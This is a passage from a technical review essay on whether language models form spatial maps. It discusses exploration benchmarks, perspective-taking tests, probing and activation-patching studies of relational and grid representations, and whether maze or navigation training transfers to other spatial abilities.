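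GPT-5.2 lost about as much in text, where its score fell from 83.9 to 72.0, so poor exploration seems to be a separate problem from reading images. Poor exploration also makes a low score hard to interpret, because a model that never looked behind the door can't place the objects there, however good it is at building maps. In the image world, GPT-5.2's loss grew from about 8 points with two rooms to 12 with four.

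Some later models also gain little from exploring. *Seeking in Space* (November 2026) tested Claude Haiku on questions that could not be answered from the starting view. Claude Haiku averaged 45.2 after exploring and 39.0 when it had to guess from the starting view. With less reasoning effort, it typically stopped after nine steps instead of 13, and its score fell by 5 points. GPT-6.1 Terra used all the steps it was allowed, and lowering its reasoning effort made no difference.

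### Objects that have moved

To test whether the models could update their maps, Zhang and colleagues moved or turned four of the objects after the models had explored, then sent them back to find out what was different. With text, GPT-5.2 and Gemini both scored about 98 out of 100 or higher for both kinds of change. With images, GPT-5.2 scored 68.0 for moved objects and 14.3 for turned ones, and Gemini scored 82.5 and 23.9.

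Zhang and colleagues also measured whether the models' errors pulled towards the old positions, an effect they call belief inertia. For each moved object the score is

s = cos θ × exp(−‖b_new − b_old‖² / 2σ²)

Here b_old and b_new are the model's estimates of the object's position before and after the second look, and σ reflects the model's typical error on objects that did not move. The angle θ is between the arrows from the object's true new position to b_old and to b_new.

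Suppose a chair moves four squares east, and the model, which had its old position right, now places it only one square east of that position. Both arrows point west, so cos θ is 1. If σ is 2 squares, the second factor is about 0.88, which makes the score about 0.88. If the model's errors were unrelated to the old positions, the average score would be close to zero. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.35 with images and 0.13 with text, and Gemini averaged 0.14 with images and 0.06 with text.

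The results for turned objects are weaker evidence, though they look more dramatic. With images, GPT-5.2 reported the old direction for 69% of these objects and Gemini for 51%, compared with less than 10% in text. But the models could barely tell which way an object faced. A model that misreads a chair as facing north will probably make the same mistake after someone turns it, even if the model has no trouble updating its memory. To separate the two problems, researchers could show a picture of the turned chair to a fresh copy of the model that never saw the original room. If the fresh copy gets the direction right and the one that saw the room doesn't, the error comes from the old map.

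### Imagining another viewpoint

Text-only tests avoid the problem of recognition. The models' most common weakness in these tests is working out how a place would look to someone standing elsewhere or facing another way. For example, a person lying on their back with their head to the north and their feet to the south has east on their left, just as they would if they stood facing south. *SpatialText* (Jiang, Qin and Li, 2026) reports that models often answer west, probably because left and west go together on most maps and in much of what people write.

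Jiang and colleagues tested models on written descriptions of real rooms. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 78% of questions about stated facts but only 34% of those that required a change of perspective. DeepSeek-V3.2, the only large model tested, scored 91% and 86%. That result weakens their broader conclusion that current models rely on word associations and don't build coherent representations, since most of the models they tested were small.

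Even the large model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had trouble with egocentric descriptions, though. It correctly answered 89% of questions about the positions of objects when the text described a room in allocentric terms, such as "by the north wall", but 43% when the text was egocentric. There were only 28 egocentric questions of this type, but the difference is large, and a model that turned both kinds of description into the same map should do about equally well on them.

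In *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) converted a wider range of scenes into text, including streets, homes and robot workspaces. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 59.5% overall, compared with 74.4% for people. It slightly outscored people on changes of perspective, by 73% to 71%. Its largest gap was on spatial puzzles such as assembling LEGO, where it scored 34% and people scored 93%. It was also far behind people on combining several views into one layout.

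| | Gemini 3 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|
| Change of perspective | 72.7 | 71.2 |
| Rotating abstract coordinates | 45.0 | 68.0 |
| Arrangement of a scene | 44.5 | 80.0 |
| Counting objects across views | 38.9 | 73.4 |
| Writing out a map | 8.3 | 26.8 |

Names alone are not always enough to count objects across views. If one description mentions a mixer in the middle of the north view and another mentions a mixer at the left of the east view, there may be one mixer or two, and the reader has to work out whether the positions match. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by never putting two objects of the same type in a scene, which may have made their text world easier to map than the places in most real descriptions.

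The low score for writing out a map is hard to interpret because people did badly too, and the same is true of some viewpoint tests. Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, gave 13 models written descriptions of household scenes in eight languages. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered about 89% of the questions on simple facts but only about a quarter of those on viewpoint and direction. The researchers also gave a sample of the questions to at least three native speakers of each language, who could not take notes and got none of the viewpoint questions right.

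Pan and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from holding a text-only scene in working memory. Consistent with this, instructions to reason step by step raised DeepSeek's viewpoint score from 10% to 43% in a direct comparison. But a human score of zero seems too low to take at face value. Participants skipped some of the viewpoint questions, which were then counted as wrong, and people scored 82% on a similar task without instruments in Zhang and colleagues' text world.

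Writing can also help by giving a model a better format to work in. *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2026) found that turning a spatial story into a grid improved models' performance by up to 42%. Zhang and colleagues' models, by contrast, did slightly worse when they wrote out their maps first. A grid probably helps when a model can fill it in accurately and would otherwise lose track of a long chain of relations. If the model makes mistakes in the grid, it will carry them into its answer.

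### Whether a map has to be grounded in action

In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) argue from biology that reading can't fully replace moving around. They define a world model as the hidden states of the environment and a rule for how actions change them. An animal learns this rule by acting. When it turns its head or walks to a wall, it finds out immediately whether its prediction was right.

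On one view, the brain supplies much of the structure of a cognitive map itself. Grid-cell activity and spontaneous sequences in the hippocampus can appear before an animal has any experience of navigation, and movement then aligns them with the real surroundings. The same system may later support more abstract thinking. When rats learned to hold down a lever until a rising tone reached the right pitch, some cells that normally respond to places responded to particular pitches. In people, language builds on these abilities. A child, for example, handles things that break before learning the word "fragile". Robots built on language models start with words and add sight and action later.

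Words like "near" might mean less to a language model than to a person, because a person can relate them to a number of steps and the model can relate them only to other words unless someone supplies a scale. People learn to move through space before they learn to read about it, but that doesn't show that every system has to learn in that order. Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that active and passive learning might lead to similar representations of space.

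The small Qwen model that mapped an invented city from sentences supports that possibility. Someone had to supply the distances in metres, but the network didn't need to measure them.

Zhang and colleagues cite research in which exploring actively gave better spatial understanding than receiving the same observations passively. An ordinary language model can't benefit in this way during a test, because its weights are fixed and the same text produces the same hidden states whether the model or a program chose the steps. Exploring during a test can help the model only by producing better observations or prompting useful notes. Any other effect of acting must come through training.

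The usual reply to the grounding argument is that people form maps from descriptions. Jiang and colleagues cite the psychologist Barbara Tversky's theory that readers build a mental model of a described place that doesn't depend on any one viewpoint. The human participants in Zhang and colleagues' text world seem to have done something similar, since they could answer most questions about rooms they had only read about.

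This shows that text can convey the layout of a particular place, but not that someone could learn to build maps from text alone, because those readers had spent their lives moving through real rooms. Pezzulo and colleagues could say that the readers were reusing a system that movement had already trained.

Guo and colleagues found slight evidence that training on images helps a model with text-only questions. Qwen3-VL-8B, which trained on both images and text, scored 42.1%, while the text-only Qwen3-8B scored 37.9%. They suggest that seeing millions of images teaches a model what spatial words mean. But when both models reasoned at length before answering, their scores were nearly equal, at 45.7% and 45.0%. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* found no benefit from visual training when the larger Qwen models it tested solved puzzles from text. Training on images also differs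 from learning by acting in a place, so these comparisons don't show whether acting would help.

To test whether acting or sensing makes the difference, researchers could train three networks on the same walks through a set of buildings. The first would explore with a camera and choose its own movements. The second would train on recordings of those walks, so it would receive the same observations without choosing any of them. The third would train on written descriptions of the recordings. They would then test each network in new buildings with blocked corridors, using the medium it had trained on. If only the first navigated well, action itself would matter. If the second did just as well as the first and the third didn't, the descriptions would be missing something the senses supply.

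## Whether language models build coordinates or linked facts while reading

Suppose a prompt says to go 300 metres east from the fountain to the bakery, then 400 metres north to the library. A language model could keep these as two linked facts and combine them only when someone asks where the library is from the fountain. Or it could give each place a position as it reads, so that by the end of the sentence it has the library at 300 metres east and 400 metres north of the fountain. Linked facts form a labelled graph and positions form a metric map, so both count as cognitive maps. A map of real cities can come from the model's weights, but this layout is new to the model, so either kind of map has to form in the hidden states during a single reading.

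If a model stores linked facts, a question that spans six links takes more work than one that spans two. If it instead gives each place coordinates, it can compare any two places equally easily, but one early mistake puts every later place in the wrong spot.

### Three people and two relationships

Qin and colleagues ran the most direct test, using tasks about family relationships, orderings such as age, equivalence, and positive and negative effects in networks such as biological ones. None of the tasks involved places or navigation.

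The researchers tested 11 open models, with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters, in 14 settings. Each prompt stated two relationships among three people or things and then asked a question, often about a relationship that the text only implied. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters usually answered correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so their answers didn't depend on associations with the names learned in training.

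When researchers replaced Beth's hidden states with Eve's, the models named Alice as Eve's mother and treated Carol as Eve's daughter and Alice's granddaughter, although the text still said "Beth has daughter Carol". The models therefore seem to have one slot for the middle person, which both relationships share. If they had stored two separate mother-and-daughter pairs joined only by the name "Beth", changing the name in one pair would have broken the link between Alice and Carol.

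The name and the slot also seem to be separate parts of the hidden state that add together. Qin and colleagues took the hidden states for the same name in two slots and subtracted one from the other, which left only the difference between the slots. They then added this difference to one person's hidden state in a new prompt and subtracted it from another's. In most settings, the models answered as if those two people had traded places in the family.

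### Granddaughter or sister

None of this shows whether a slot is a point in a graph or a position on a map. To find out, the researchers used two prompts that differ in one word:

- Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol.
- Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol.

Carol is Alice's granddaughter in the first and Alice's sister in the second. The statement that introduces Carol is the same in both, so any difference between the hidden states at that statement must come from what the model read earlier.

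The researchers ran the first prompt but replaced the hidden states from the second relationship through to "Carol" with those from the second prompt. If these states hold only the link from Beth to Carol, the model should still answer that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. If the model instead gives each person a position as it reads, for example by counting generations from Alice, the answer should change. Carol is two generations below Alice in the first prompt and in the same generation in the second. The replaced states would carry Carol's position from the second prompt, so the model should answer that she is Alice's sister.

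Across tasks and models, the answers mostly matched the predictions of the linked-facts account. Assigning positions while reading would have been more like path integration.

There were exceptions, mainly in family trees. In some conditions the answers shifted towards the second prompt, and in a few they nearly matched it. The hidden states at words like "has daughter" also depended on the relationship before them, so the models apparently did some combining as they read. Qin and colleagues don't know why this happens for only some questions, but suggest that the training data may be the reason. English has single words for many two-step family relationships, such as "granddaughter", which may train models to combine the steps. If so, compass directions might be another exception, because "north-east" also combines two steps in one word.

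With only three people, positions also offer little advantage, since a model never has to combine more than two links. They would be much more useful in a town with 20 landmarks. The small transformer trained on random walks through grids shows that transformers can keep positions, but it was trained on hardly anything else.

### Planting a false memory

Qin and colleagues also traced how the models get from a name to a slot and back. In a transformer, each hidden state produces pairs of keys and values. The key determines which later words retrieve the pair, and the value is the information they receive. To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model has to find Beth's slot from her name, move to the mother's slot, and then find the name that goes with it. The researchers found separate sets of pairs for the first and last steps.

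A street atlas works similarly. You use the index to find a street whose name you know, and the labels on the map to name a street you have found. If someone changes a label but not the index, you get different answers depending on whether you start from the index or the map.

The researchers made such a change by editing the pairs that lead from Alice's slot to her name so that they led to "Daisy" instead. The models still output "Beth" as Alice's daughter but now output "Daisy" as Beth's mother, so no single family tree fits both answers.

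This is good evidence that the researchers found parts of the network that the models actually use. It doesn't help determine whether the models use links or positions, because a map with coordinates could also have a wrong label. But it weakens one argument against maps in language models. Vafa and colleagues treat contradictory answers as a sign that a model has no coherent map, but the contradictory answers here came from an orderly structure with one wrong name in it.

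### A grid world in full view

Studies with spatial prompts are closer to navigation, but they don't separate the two accounts as clearly. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B the whole layout of a grid world as text, with one symbol per square. The model had to reach a goal one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

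The researchers recorded hidden states at the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. They gave a probe one of these states and the coordinates of a square, and it predicted what the square contained. A nonlinear probe correctly identified 75.7% of squares on 11 by 11 grids, its best result, while a linear probe managed 39.1%. The nonlinear probe was good at finding the agent and the goal, but much less clear about walls. Even on the largest grids, its best guesses for the agent and the goal were each less than two squares off on average, although it often marked several neighbouring squares as well.

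The 75.7% is hard to judge without a baseline, because a probe could learn which squares are usually walls from their coordinates, without using the hidden state. The results for the agent and the goal are better evidence because their positions varied.

The model didn't need clear walls in its map because the grid was still in the prompt, and it could retrieve any part of the grid through attention. Similarly, the sighted agents in simulated houses could look at a wall instead of storing it.

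Arghal and colleagues also compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of its moves were the best available on that map, but about 87% were the best available on the real grid. The model must therefore have been using information that the decoded map lacks. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% would have been right on the decoded map. The researchers take this as a sign that many errors come from an imprecise map. They may be right, but on open floor two of the four moves are often equally good, so many wrong moves would count as right even on a poor map.

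After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the map that probes decoded from its states fell from 75% to 60%. The accuracy of a decoder trained to predict the model's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. For plans of five moves or more, decoding worked better from the states before reasoning, but even then it got the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. The model seems to start with a rough picture of the whole grid and end with a decision about what to do next.

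The evidence that the model uses this map is weak. When the researchers changed a single layer at the kind of position where the probe had found the map, the model's moves stayed the same. They could affect its moves only by changing all layers at once, either at the grid's symbols or at the last token before the move. This is consistent with the model relying more on the text of the grid than on any summary of it.

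Reasoning also makes the distinction between the two accounts less clear. Qin and colleagues point out that the words a model writes while reasoning produce their own hidden states, which the model can retrieve when it writes later words. A model could therefore start with linked facts and turn them into coordinates as it writes.

### Directions and positions in short texts

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked the more basic question of whether a model represents directions consistently. They gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model short sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and recorded its hidden states at the end of each. If the model represents directions like arrows on a map, its representations of "left" and "right" should point opposite ways, and its representation of "above and right" should be the sum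 of those for "above" and "right".

After the researchers reduced the hidden states to three dimensions, the sum of two directions was on average only 6 degrees away from the direction for the matching diagonal. But in the full hidden states the angle was 67 degrees, and 90 degrees would mean no relationship. Projecting a few directions onto three dimensions chosen to fit them can make them look tidier than they are. Sentences about diagonals also contain the words for both directions, so their hidden states might resemble the sum for that reason alone.

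The researchers then added one of these directions to the hidden state just before the model answered a question about where an object was. The model named the intended direction 74.3% of the time overall. It did so every time for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5% of the time for "behind". The directions therefore affect the model's answers, but possibly only by making a particular word more likely. A stronger test would change where the cup is and then ask about the lamp beside it. The results fit a consistent set of labels for links at least as well as they fit a coordinate system for objects.

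*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three tasks that require combining several facts. In the first, the model read statements such as "A is left of B" and "B is above C" and had to relate two objects that no statement connected directly. In the second, it had to keep track of which way someone was facing after a series of turns. The third gave a starting position and a list of operations, such as moves and rotations, and asked for the final position. Each task had versions in English, Chinese and Arabic, and the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

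The instruction-tuned Qwen model correctly answered 49% of the English questions about relationships, 28% of those about turning and 62% of those about final positions. A linear probe could recover positions only roughly. Its best R² in English was 0.37 for relationships and 0.40 for final positions, so its typical error was still nearly 80% of the error from always guessing the average. The probe could not recover which way the person was facing at all. The position information was strongest in the middle layers and weakened towards the last layers.

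The Llama model's results show that a probe score can be a poor measure of ability. Probes could read positions from Llama about as well as from Qwen, but Llama answered no more than 4% of the questions correctly in any task or language. That is far worse than guessing, so the model probably failed to give its answers in the required form.

An and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Only 12% to 18% of the spatial features were shared between tasks. This low overlap does not support the idea that one map serves every spatial question, although features may be hard to match across tasks when they come from different layers.

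The weak codes still affected the model's answers. In the task about final positions, inserting middle-layer states representing a different position shifted the answers towards that position, and removing the most important spatial features lowered accuracy by 14.5%. The reported drop for the turning task was larger, at 29%, but accuracy there was already close to chance, so it is unclear how it could have fallen that far.

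Both accounts are consistent with a probe reading a position from the middle layers, because the model might have calculated that position while reading the description or only once it reached the question.

### When a walk in the prompt turns into a grid

Better evidence for geometry comes from prompts that repeat the same links many times. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a 4 by 4 grid and took a random walk over it. They gave the resulting list of words to Llama-3.1-8B without mentioning a grid. As the list got longer, the arrangement of the words' hidden states changed. When the researchers averaged the recent hidden states for each word and plotted their two directions of greatest variation, the words formed a recognisable grid. Words placed on rings and honeycombs also formed those shapes.

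To measure this, the researchers used a quantity called Dirichlet energy, which is the sum over all linked pairs of words i and j of

‖h_i − h_j‖²

where h_i is the average hidden state for word i. The energy is low when neighbours are close together. For example, suppose that four words lie in a row, each linked to the next, and that each hidden state is a single number. If the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the three links contribute 1 each, for a total of 3. If the two middle words swap numbers, the row reads 1, 3, 2, 4, and the total is 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. A model could bring the energy down to zero by giving every word the same hidden state, but the words stayed distinct.

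The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model got much better at predicting a valid next word. Park and colleagues also proved that hidden states that minimise the energy while staying distinct produce a map-like picture when plotted this way. The mathematics resembles that of word embeddings, where patterns that vary slowly across a map come first.

The new layout didn't always replace what the model had learned in training. When the researchers put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the usual order still dominated the hidden states, and the scrambled ring appeared only in the next two directions.

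They then moved the last word of the walk on this internal map by changing the two main coordinates of its hidden state to those of another word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time on the grid, compared with 17% without the change. Changing three coordinates raised this to 68%. So the geometry has some effect on the prediction but doesn't fully determine it.

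However, the model may not need a map for this task. Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that simple copying is enough. Induction circuits are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that came after it. In a random walk, that word is always a valid neighbour of the current one. Arditi reports that disabling the attention heads that make up these circuits substantially worsens performance.

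The geometry could also arise because the hidden state at each word keeps a trace of the previous word. Averaging each word's hidden states over a long walk would then blend that word with its neighbours. Words that share neighbours would have similar averages, so a plot of the averages would look like the grid even if the model never uses a grid.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that language models use both copying and a representation of the whole layout. They mixed walks over a grid with walks over a ring of the same 16 words, and found both shapes in separate directions of the hidden states. When they transplanted late hidden states from a grid prompt into a ring prompt, the model favoured pairs of words that were neighbours on the grid, including pairs that never occurred together in the ring prompt.

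This result may not show that the model knows the layout, because the transplanted states came from a prompt in which it had read a long walk over the grid. Those states could already have contained the words the model was about to copy. The researchers' measure of how close neighbours are in the hidden states also didn't improve with a longer ring walk, going from 0.785 to 0.828, where lower is better.

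The more important test is whether a model can use the grid for something other than continuing the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, reproduced the geometry in three Gemma models and one OLMo model. After the walk, they gave the models a few example pairs, each consisting of a word and the word two squares below it, and asked them to complete a new pair. Words two squares apart never appear next to each other in a walk, so copying a neighbour doesn't help.

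The models answered correctly at most about 40% of the time. When the prompt stated every word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule wasn't too hard. The models also had trouble naming a valid next word when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer, even though the geometry was just as good. Lepori and colleagues call these representations largely "inert", meaning that the information is there but the model can't use it.

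The results were similar for GPT-5 and two Gemini 2.5 models, the strongest tested, which were allowed to reason in writing. They did fairly well when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models answered almost perfectly when given the coordinates. Newer models may do better, but these results show that building a map from a walk is very different from being given one.

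### How training turns links into geometry

When a model learns links in training, they can form a more useful geometry. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on large star-shaped graphs, in which many separate paths of equal length lead outwards from a hub. The models learned every link and some complete paths. The researchers then gave them the far end of a path they had never seen whole and asked for its first place after the hub.

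The models succeeded on graphs with up to 50,000 places, in some cases with 100% accuracy, even when training on paths scored only the first place on each path. A model that stores only links would have to trace the path back one place at a time, for as many as ten steps, before giving any answer. Learning to do this without help at the intermediate steps should be extremely hard.

The researchers explain this by contrasting two ways to store links. In a lookup table, each place u has an arbitrary vector Φ(u), and a separate matrix W records which places are linked. The model scores v as the next place after u by

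Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

which is high only if u and v are directly linked. In geometric storage, the links shape the vectors themselves, and the score is just

Φ(u)ᵀ Φ(v)

Suppose every place on one path has a vector close to (1, 0) and every place on another has a vector close to (0, 1). The far end of the first path then scores about 1 with the place where that path starts and about 0 with the place where the other path starts. The model only has to choose the neighbour of the hub that best matches the far end, without tracing the path. The trained models' vectors showed this pattern.

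The pattern also appeared in models trained only on individual links, so practice at finding paths can't be the cause. The models could also have learned a lookup table. On tiny graphs, a wide model could form one within two training steps, while the geometry took about 100. The same networks could also fit the links with a lookup table when the researchers froze the vectors. Noroozizadeh and colleagues traced the geometry in a much simpler network to the way that network minimises its prediction errors, but they say they can't yet explain the geometry in transformers.

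Earlier researchers had found that transformers fail at the same task when the links are in the prompt, even on tiny graphs. They fail because once the first place on a path is known, each later one follows directly from the links in the prompt, so training on the later places does not teach the model how to choose the first. The failure therefore does not establish that models store geometry in their weights and links in their hidden states, even though that idea seems to fit the invented city of Xia and colleagues, whose metric map a language model learned by training on distances and bearings.

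Repetition might explain more of the difference. A model encounters the same links many times during training or in a long random walk, whereas Qin and colleagues stated each relationship only once. Perhaps models begin with linked facts and develop geometry only with enough repetition. If so, most descriptions of real places would leave them with linked facts, because such descriptions mention each connection only once or twice.

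### A version with streets

The granddaughter experiment would work just as well with a town. The first prompt would be "From the fountain, go 300 metres east to the bakery, then 400 metres north to the library." The second would have "west" instead of "east". Researchers would run the model on the first prompt, replace its hidden states from "then" onwards with those from the second, and ask where the library is.

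| Question | If the model stores links | If the model stores positions |
|---|---|---|
| Library from the fountain | 500 m, north-east | 500 m, north-west |
| Library from the bakery | 400 m, north | About 720 m, north-west |

The second question is more revealing. If the model stores positions, the bakery is still 300 metres east of the fountain, but the library's transplanted position is 300 metres west and 400 metres north of the fountain. The model should then contradict the explicit statement that the library is 400 metres north of the bakery. That answer would be hard to explain if the model had stored only links.

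Repeating the experiment with longer routes would show whether models switch to representing positions when there are more places to keep track of. Stating every connection once in some prompts and 20 times in others would test whether repetition produces a geometric representation. Researchers should run these experiments first on models that answer immediately, since a model that reasons in writing might work out coordinates in that text.

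Another test, which doesn't require access to hidden states, is to change the order of the sentences in a description. In these models, the hidden state at each word depends only on the text up to that word. If a description covers two separate parts of a town and connects them only in its last sentence, the model can't place the second part relative to the first until the end, and it can't go back and change the earlier hidden states. A model that relies on positions should therefore do much worse on this description than on one that connects each new place to those already described. The order should matter much less for a model that stores links.

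## Whether spatial learning from navigation carries over to language models

If language models usually store a description as linked facts, practice at finding routes might teach them to work out the layout instead. Models trained on mazes and simulated houses generally improve at the task they practise. It is harder to show that navigation in particular causes gains on other tasks, or that those gains come from changes in the models' hidden states. A separate question is whether transformers, by design, already look up places the way the hippocampus does.

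### From mazes to real maps

Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that also accepts images, on 4,700 small mazes. Given a picture of each maze, the model had to write the moves from start to goal, a path of at most five steps. One copy was trained to reproduce correct paths. Another wrote eight answers for each maze, and reward-based training made the better ones more likely.

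The researchers then tested both copies on real maps without further training. Route lengths in the table are multiples of the shortest route's length, so 1 is the best possible score.

| | Before training | Reproducing paths | Learning from rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail maps, route length | 2.29 | 1.90 | 1.47 |
| Google Maps, route length | 1.61 | 1.80 | 1.30 |
| Urban maps, route length | 1.93 | 1.94 | 1.91 |
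| Transit maps, short questions correct | 13.3% | 15.4% | 14.5% |
| Transit maps, long questions correct | 6.0% | 4.1% | 7.5% |

Learning from rewards helped a lot on some maps and hardly at all on others. Both copies trained on the same mazes, so exposure to mazes can't explain the difference between them. But on long transit questions, the reward-trained copy wrote 121 tokens, compared with 61 for the original model. Rewards for solving arithmetic problems might also teach a model to reason longer, so a copy trained that way would be a useful control.

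Shen and colleagues argue that the rewards produced a new ability. The original model never solved a five-step maze, even with 1,024 attempts at each, while the trained model solved all of them within 128 attempts. However, choosing five moves at random would give a 63% chance of solving a given maze at least once in 1,024 attempts. The original model must have been failing systematically, perhaps by stopping too early, and training could correct that without teaching the model much about space.

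The results for longer mazes are better evidence. The training data had no six-step mazes, but the trained model solved 0.5% of them on the first attempt, compared with about 0.02% for random moves. It never solved a maze of eight or more steps.

### Slightly larger mazes

High scores on familiar kinds of maze are weak evidence of transfer. *AlphaMaze* (2025), the source of Shen and colleagues' mazes, reports that a language model solved 86% of written mazes after training on correct paths and 93% after further training with rewards. In *Latent Sketchpad* (2025), training raised the success rate of Google's Gemma 3 from 5.8% to 70% on mazes of up to 5 by 5 squares, but only from 0.5% to 8% on 6 by 6 mazes.

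The intermediate steps a model learns to write seem to matter a great deal. In *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 1,000 maps, in which a player has to reach a treasure without falling into a lake. The training maps ranged from 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 squares, and the test maps went up to 10 by 10.

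Copies that learned to answer directly, or to describe each step only in words, did not generalize to larger maps. The best copy received each map as coordinates and learned to describe each move and then write the updated coordinates. It solved 92% of the larger maps. When the goal was farther away than was possible in any training map, the best result was 83% after training with one correct route per map and 91% after training with several. Accuracy also fell sharply on routes with many turns.

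Updating written coordinates after every move is a form of path integration done in the text. These results therefore show that a language model can learn to track its position in writing, but not that navigation training gives it an internal map.

### Whether navigation is the useful part

*Beyond Spatial Benchmarks* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains the most careful comparison of training data. The researchers tested how well Qwen3-VL-8B could find objects, such as a sofa, in unfamiliar simulated houses. They trained copies of the model on different descriptions of the same scenes, none of which included the correct move, and repeated each experiment three times. The original model succeeded on 59.2% of trips.

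Training on descriptions of colours and materials lowered success by 1.7 points with one set of scenes and 3.0 with another. Spatial relations that ignored the goal changed it by −1.0 and +0.3 points, and information about the goal without spatial relations changed it by −1.0 and +1.3. Only spatial relations connected to the goal raised success with both sets, by 2.5 and 2.9 points. These gains are small, but the comparison shows that they did not come simply from extra training on pictures of houses.

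After fuller training, including examples of good moves, the model succeeded on 77.4% of trips. Training on spatial relations connected to navigation also improved scores on several general spatial benchmarks, but the score on one barely changed and the score on another fell. Transfer in the opposite direction was worse. Huang and colleagues tested five models that other researchers had specialised for spatial questions, and all five navigated less well than the models they were built from, with success falling from 40.3% to 13.7% in one case.

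*MultihopSpatial* (2026) reports better transfer. Training Qwen3-VL-4B on multi-step spatial questions improved its scores on five other spatial benchmarks and the performance of robots that used the model. But those robots mainly handled objects and did not have to navigate buildings.

Models can also improve on spatial tests without navigation training. *SpatialBlock* (2026) reports that training on 15,000 artificial block-stacking problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on spatial benchmarks by 25.1%, to 51.3%. A study of maze training should therefore include a copy of the model that gets the same amount of training on block-stacking problems instead. If both copies improve equally on street maps, the improvement does not depend on training with mazes specifically.

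### The cost to other abilities

Training on one kind of task can damage a model's other abilities. In *SIMS-V* (2025), training on simulated indoor scenes raised a video model's score on questions about real surroundings by 8.6%, and its general video scores stayed about the same. The model scored somewhat lower on other benchmarks, which the paper attributes to training only on the new data. *SpatialBlock* found no drop on a general test of visual understanding.

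The clearest loss involves language. In *Active Exploring like a Pigeon* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on spatial questions got much better at following simple instructions in a simulated home, but its scores fell to zero on instructions that required common sense or had complicated wording. Adding another language model to interpret the instructions raised those scores to only 15.0 and 6.7. The paper attributes the failure to a mismatch between the tasks, but the model probably also lost some of its ability to understand language, since the scores fell during training.

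These tests all involve images or simulated surroundings. Researchers could easily add tests of ordinary text, such as reading comprehension, before and after training on mazes.

### A better score or a different representation

Higher scores don't show that a model has a better map. When Baumgartner and colleagues gave their route model extra training, its routes improved but its method stayed the same. Li and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which transformers trained on mazes developed hidden states that recorded which squares were connected, but those networks learned only mazes.

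The probe that Arghal and colleagues used to decode the squares of a grid would be a good starting point for a before-and-after test. Researchers could fit a separate probe to each of three models: the original, a copy trained on mazes and a copy trained on blocks. They could then compare the probes' accuracy on street layouts that none of the models had seen. If the probe for the maze-trained copy did best, they could edit that copy's hidden state so that the probe decoded an open street as closed. If the copy's route then avoided the street, that would show that the model uses the information the probe decodes.

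### Starting a navigator from a language model

Engineers more often do the reverse and build navigation systems from language models that can process images. This works to some extent. The model that Huang and colleagues started with found its target on 59.2% of trips before any navigation training, although a separate program proposed the directions it could walk in.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I Need, Dream What I Want*, trained Qwen3-VL-4B on about 4.7 million navigation examples and 390,000 questions about images. The trained model succeeded 83.8% of the time on one benchmark of following instructions through buildings, 20 points more than the previous best. Before each move, the system predicts a representation of the scene 0.4 to 1.6 seconds later. A decoder can recover from this prediction which space is free and which is occupied, although training never required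 it. The prediction covers only the next moment, not the layout of a building.

Researchers could find out how much the language training contributes by training the same network on the same navigation data from random weights. They could also start from a network trained only on images, since the pretrained model's ability to recognise objects may matter more than its training on text.

### Moving a map into a language model

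No study appears to have put a navigation agent's learned map into a language model. Work on transfer in navigation has other aims, such as finding which skills carry over between ground robots, drones and cars when one model trains on data from all of them (Kong, Guo and colleagues, *What Transfers in Navigation?*, 2026).

The transplant experiment with blind agents suggests a way to test whether spatial learning carries over. After an agent has crossed an unfamiliar house, a small trained converter could turn the agent's final hidden state into a few vectors that a language model receives in place of words. The language model's weights would stay fixed. Researchers would then ask the model for a route to a third place, or for a detour around a newly closed door.

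The test should use new houses and a simple converter, because a powerful converter could make the results hard to interpret, as a powerful decoder does with the agents' floor plans. The controls would also be similar. One would use the memory of an untrained network moved along the same route, and the other would replace the memory with a written list of the agent's positions and collisions. Swapping in a memory from a different house should change the answers to fit that house.

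This would transfer a map of one house, but not the ability to map new ones. To transfer that ability, researchers would probably have to reuse weights, for example by training a transformer to navigate and inserting some of its layers into a language model. The right comparison would be a language model with layers from a network trained equally long on a different task.

### Attention as a memory for places

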